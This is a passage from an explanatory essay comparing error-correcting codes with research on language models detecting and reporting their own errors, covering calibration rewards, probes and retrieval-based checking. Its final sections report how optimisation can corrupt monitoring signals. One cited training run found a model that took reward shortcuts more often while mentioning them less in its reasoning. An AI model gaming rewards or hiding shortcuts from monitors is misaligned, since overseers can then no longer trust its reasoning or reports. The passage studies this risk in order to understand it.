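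Simpler methods that group the hidden states without any logical rule gave similar results. Contrast-consistent search therefore seems to find whatever differs most between the two hidden states of a pair. On ordinary prompts, the largest difference may well be which answer is correct, which would explain why Burns and colleagues got good results.

More rules would narrow the choice of features. Just as Hamming's code has three overlapping checks, a logical code could add rules for "and", "or" and "if". These would rule out the letter-counting feature, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but has an even number of letters only if exactly one part does. However, a consistent set of false beliefs would pass every logical test. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because a language model can also represent what some other person or character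 believes.

The parity rule is the only part of the method that is a real property of error-detecting codes. If a probe rates both a statement and its negation as true, it must be wrong about one of them, whatever the subject. But there is no reason for training to select the codeword that matches the truth.

### A "syndrome" for sentences

Two papers from 2026 explicitly use terms from coding theory. Surendrababu and Nagaraj (2026), in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence with Reliability and Security (DAIReS)*, look for a syndrome in sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. Here a separate model computes it from the finished text, without using the hidden states of the model that wrote the sentence.

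The construction starts with a set of normal sentences. After subtracting their average embedding, μ, the method finds the direction *u* along which they vary least. It calls this direction the generator matrix and everything at right angles to it the parity check. The syndrome of an embedding *x* is what remains after removing the part along *u*:

*s* = (*I* − *uu*ᵀ)(*x* − μ)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The method compares the sizes of the syndromes in a new batch of text with those of the normal sentences.

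A parity-check matrix sends every codeword to zero, but this formula does nearly the reverse. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and normal sentences vary widely in the first and hardly at all in the second. A normal sentence at (3, 0.1) and an abnormal one at (3, 2) both get the syndrome (3, 0). To work like a parity check, the formula would have to keep the second number, which is close to zero for the normal sentence (0.1) and large for the abnormal one (2).

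The rule is also not fixed in advance, because the method computes a new *u* for every batch it tests. For text from language models, each batch had about 50 sentences, and each sentence's embedding has 768 numbers. Fifty points around their own average span at most 49 dimensions, so there is always a direction in which they do not vary, and removing it changes nothing. Apart from a scaling step that Surendrababu and Nagaraj add, the size of the syndrome is then the distance of a sentence from the average of its batch. They use "syndrome", "generator" and "parity check" only as names, and they acknowledge that their method is not an error-correcting code.

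The distance may still be useful for detecting nonsense, the task they chose. They asked five chatbots to explain how meaning works while also describing their own choice of words, and the replies broke down into sentences such as "Meaning arises through the act of describing arising." The plotted syndrome distributions look different for sensible and nonsensical text, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Detecting nonsense is also different from detecting false statements. "The war ended in 1643" is as coherent as "the war ended in 1648", and an embedding that captures the general meaning of a sentence will place the two close together.

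### Sparse checks against documents

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SERC*, take their model from low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager developed in the early 1960s. In these codes, each check covers only a few bits and each bit falls under several checks. The decoder passes estimates back and forth between bits and checks until they agree, a procedure called belief propagation. SERC treats a language model's draft as a damaged codeword and repairs it in several steps:

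1. The system searches the web for the subject of the question. If the draft is about someone else with the same name, the model starts again with the search results in front of it.
2. The model splits each sentence of the draft into single facts.
3. For each sentence, it writes one search query that covers all the facts in it and summarises what the search returns.
4. It marks each fact as supported, contradicted or not found.
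5. It corrects the contradicted facts, deletes those it could not find and rewrites the text from what is left.

In the main test, models wrote short biographies. The score, FactScore, is the share of their facts that a reference source supports. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score gives a rough count of the true facts per biography, and the rest count as false.

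| Method | Facts | Share supported | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23.9 | 0.60 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Self-checking without documents | 17.2 | 0.56 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| RARR, an earlier method with documents | 23.0 | 0.80 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | 18.5 | 0.86 | 15.9 | 2.7 |

SERC removed almost three quarters of the false facts and left 78% as many facts as the draft had. Self-checking, in which the model wrote questions about its own draft and answered them from memory, removed more true facts than false ones. SERC did not improve the draft without documents either, and in a test on 20 biographies the score fell from 0.68 for the first draft to 0.67. The earlier method RARR left more true facts than SERC but also more false ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a false fact does.

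Sparse checks, which group facts together, save work, but it is less clear whether they improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared one query per sentence with one query per fact. For the model with 8 billion weights, the sparse version used 46% fewer tokens and scored 0.86 instead of 0.70. But 0.86 is also the score from the main test, even though the first drafts scored differently in the two tests, so the two versions may not have worked on the same biographies. For a model with 14 billion weights, the scores were nearly equal (0.815 and 0.813) and the sparse version used 33% fewer tokens.

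A parity check gives one result for a whole group of bits, and the decoder locates an error by comparing overlapping groups, as when two failed checks pointed to bit 5 in Hamming's code. In SERC, each fact belongs to one sentence and gets its own verdict, so there are no overlapping results to combine. Its "belief propagation" is a single pass in which the model adjusts related facts. For instance, after the search showed that a supposed cricketer played rugby, the model also replaced his "fast bowling" with "ball-carrying". Without the first step, a similar correction produced a man who was both an ornithologist and a former footballer. SERC also has no minimum distance, so there is no number of errors it is certain to catch.

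Like a real code, SERC uses a check whose information does not come from the damaged message. The documents it retrieves can contradict something the model learned in training, which repeated sampling and rules of logic cannot reliably do. They can even supply a stranger's birthday, if someone has published it. The check protects against errors only to the extent that the documents are correct and independent of the training text. If the search returns the same mistaken web page from which the model learned about the Seine, SERC will mark the error as supported. It will also delete a true fact that no page mentions.

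## Training a network to report its own reliability

When no documents are available to expose a falsehood that a model has learned, developers can instead train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The models in the intervention experiments had not been trained to act on their error signals, and training could teach them to do so. It also brings in knowledge from outside the network, because someone has to mark the training answers as right or wrong.

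### Predicting "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained language models with up to 52 billion weights to predict whether they could answer a question. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and marked each one right or wrong. They then trained an extra output, read at the question's last token, to predict the marks. If 12 of the 30 answers are right, the best prediction is 0.4. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

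Models trained only on trivia could also tell, to a useful degree, which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions they would get right. Their probabilities were often badly off on these new tasks, but their ranking of questions by how likely they were to answer correctly held up better. The same thing happened when Azaria and Mitchell had to find a new threshold for their probe.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the model had been trained on bare questions. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised the score most, wrong hints raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

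The score could still mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design but with different training text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. General difficulty cannot explain why each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

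A second test swapped the training labels. A predictor of model A's successes reached an AUROC of 0.863 whether it started from model A or model B. For B's successes, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. Another model can therefore learn most of what P(IK) measures. P(IK) is also computed before the model answers, so it cannot check whether a particular answer is right.

### Proper scoring rules

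Training a model to state its confidence in a finished answer requires a reward that is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of stated confidence and outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

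Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this score from the usual reward for a right answer. With stated confidence *q*, the reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

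The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability, *p*. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right.

Suppose the model's answer is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
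| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A reward for correctness alone would pay 0.6 on average whatever confidence the model stated, so it gives no reason to admit doubt.

Training on the Brier score alone would not work either, because it could favour deliberately wrong answers. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.24, while one that gives a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives no penalty. The correctness term removes this incentive, but only because the Brier score is bounded. The logarithmic score is also proper but is unbounded. It penalises a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Combined with the same correctness term, it would give the accurate 60% forecast an average reward of −0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

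The probability *p* depends on the information available to the model. For a stranger's birthday, the model's confidence in any date should be about 1/365.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues used the reward to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates responses, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each response contained the model's reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1.

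They trained it on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining two paragraphs. Every prompt had eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts included both needed paragraphs, a third included one and a third included neither. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the confidence and the share of right answers within each of ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The first three number columns are for HotpotQA and the last three for the unfamiliar datasets.

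| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
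| Combined reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. But low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since a program that attached a confidence of 62% to every answer would have a calibration error near zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better (AUROC 0.72) than the trained confidence did (0.69). On familiar questions, then, the training mainly put the model's confidence on an accurate scale. Some of the ranking may also come from detecting that the prompt lacks a needed paragraph, rather than from detecting an error in the answer.

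The results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence that the model learned something general. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities. But the calibration error was 0.21, so the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average.

The combined reward compared less favourably after training on mathematics. The model trained with it reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems, while a second model trained as a judge reached 0.78. Damani and colleagues matched the judge by first showing the model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but this warm-up lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

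The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When the model trained with it skipped the written analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding such an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

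Stated probabilities can also be checked without knowing the answer. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 1. The trained model's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar data. A sum above 1 means that at least one of the confidences is too high, but the check does not identify which one.

### A small head on a frozen model

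Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a separate network on its internal states. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built an add-on called Gnosis with about 5 million weights. Most of the probes described earlier use one hidden state, but Gnosis uses the last layer's hidden states at every token and the attention patterns from all layers. It compresses both to a fixed size, so the computation it adds hardly grows with the length of the response, and outputs the probability that the answer is right.

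The training set had two responses to each of about 14,000 mathematics problems and one response to each of 40,000 trivia questions. A program labelled the responses by comparing them with the known answers. For the largest model tested, with 20 billion weights, generating the data and training the head cost about $25. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights.

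| Source of the score | Contest mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate judging model, 8 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The training did not include the academic questions, so some of the signal carries over to new subjects. Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per response, while the judging model took roughly 1 to 2.5 seconds. An outside model with more knowledge could still do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 on the small model's trivia answers, and it scored 0.92 on the 20-billion-weight model's mathematics answers, compared with 0.85 for Gnosis.

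Gnosis is nearly as accurate from the first 40% of a response as from all of it, and Ghasemabadi and Niu propose using it to stop failing attempts early. However, the mathematics test mixed contests of very different difficulty. A head that only detected hard problems would also be accurate early, as Yuan and colleagues' probe was after a single step.

The head also worked on related models. A head trained on the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen scored 0.93 on mathematics when applied to the 4-billion-weight version, compared with 0.96 for a head trained on the larger model. Like the label swap with P(IK), this suggests that models that work in similar ways share much of the signal. The head transferred less well between models that write long reasoning and models that answer directly.

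Gnosis leaves the model frozen, so it adds a detector, like the receiver in an error-detecting code, but no redundancy. The detector can only use information that the network already computes, a limit that an engineer could not accept for a check bit. Changing the network itself requires feeding the detector's output back into training.

### Internal detectors as training rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this for false claims in long answers. Checking such claims is expensive, because a judge has to search the web for each one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro do so for a set of answers and trained probes to imitate its verdicts from the hidden states of Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights. The probes then replaced the judge during reinforcement learning:

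1. One probe marks which stretches of the answer are factual claims.
2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When it raises an alarm, the model chooses in a separate prompt to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of clarity and relevance, which the original model supplies.

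The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, and 13 from retracting or correcting claims it had already made. The other 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not improve just by saying less.

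Much of the gain did not require training the model. The original Gemma, with the same detectors and inserted repairs, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

In actual use, the detectors caught 56 of every 100 false claims, and 85% of their alarms were justified. Of those 56 claims, the model properly corrected about 12 and retracted about 20. These rates are useful, but far from the guarantees of an error-detecting code. The same judge supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so a mistake by the judge could affect both, although Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand.

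Reading the hidden states with probes worked better than asking the model. When the system chose among 256 candidate repairs using Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10, its success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when it used the probes. The probes were also cheaper. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the web-searching judge.

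### How optimisation can spoil a signal

A reward based on the Brier score is calculated from a known answer, and the model can raise it only by being right more often or by stating more accurately how likely it is to be right. A probe's output is an estimate, so a model rewarded on that output can also raise its reward by changing the internal states the probe reads.

The earlier probe, with coefficients 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of −0.3, gave the hidden state (2, 0.5) an error probability of 0.85. Suppose the first number in the hidden state reflects the error and the second reflects the topic. If training raises the second number to 3.5, the weighted sum falls from 1.7 to −0.7 and the error probability falls to 0.33, although the answer is just as wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens any change that raises the reward.

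Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by having the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could then raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own hidden states. After training, the reward probes chose equally good repairs whether they read the new model's states or the frozen copy's. The signal thus survived 360 training steps, but they caution that further optimisation might still circumvent it.

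In one case, optimisation did spoil a signal, though in a model's written reasoning rather than its hidden states. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small, non-production training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning the reward without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

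Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the drop.

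Anyone who counted shortcuts from the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the problem grew. A probe on the hidden states might still have caught the silent shortcuts, because the training pressure was only on the written words. Training against the probe would put its signal under the same pressure.

### A fixed rule and a trained signal

Further training can change a learned confidence signal, even when the training has an unrelated purpose. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correctness alone raised the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. A trained confidence therefore needs a new test after each round of training. An engineer who adds new kinds of message to a network link doesn't have to retest parity, because the messages cannot change the rule that produces the check bit.

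The trained signal also comes from the same weights and training data as the answer it checks. Even an add-on head with its own weights takes as input hidden states that the answer's errors have already affected. The output codes with a reject option had a similar weakness.

Calibration does not remove this dependence. Suppose a model recalls 1,000 claims in the same way, and 80 of them are falsehoods from its training text. If nothing in the hidden states distinguishes the 80, a perfectly calibrated model gives all 1,000 a confidence of 92%. That figure matches the model's accuracy across the group but doesn't show which claims are false. Guesses are easier to flag, as the refusal training on Llama showed.

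Labels can help if the falsehoods have something in common. If many of the 80 concern rivers, training can lower the model's confidence in everything it recalls about rivers, including the facts it has right. Lowering its confidence in the Seine answer alone requires a correct label for that question or for closely related ones. If the answer key wrongly lists the Seine as the longest river in France, the model gets the maximum reward of 1 for giving that answer with full confidence.
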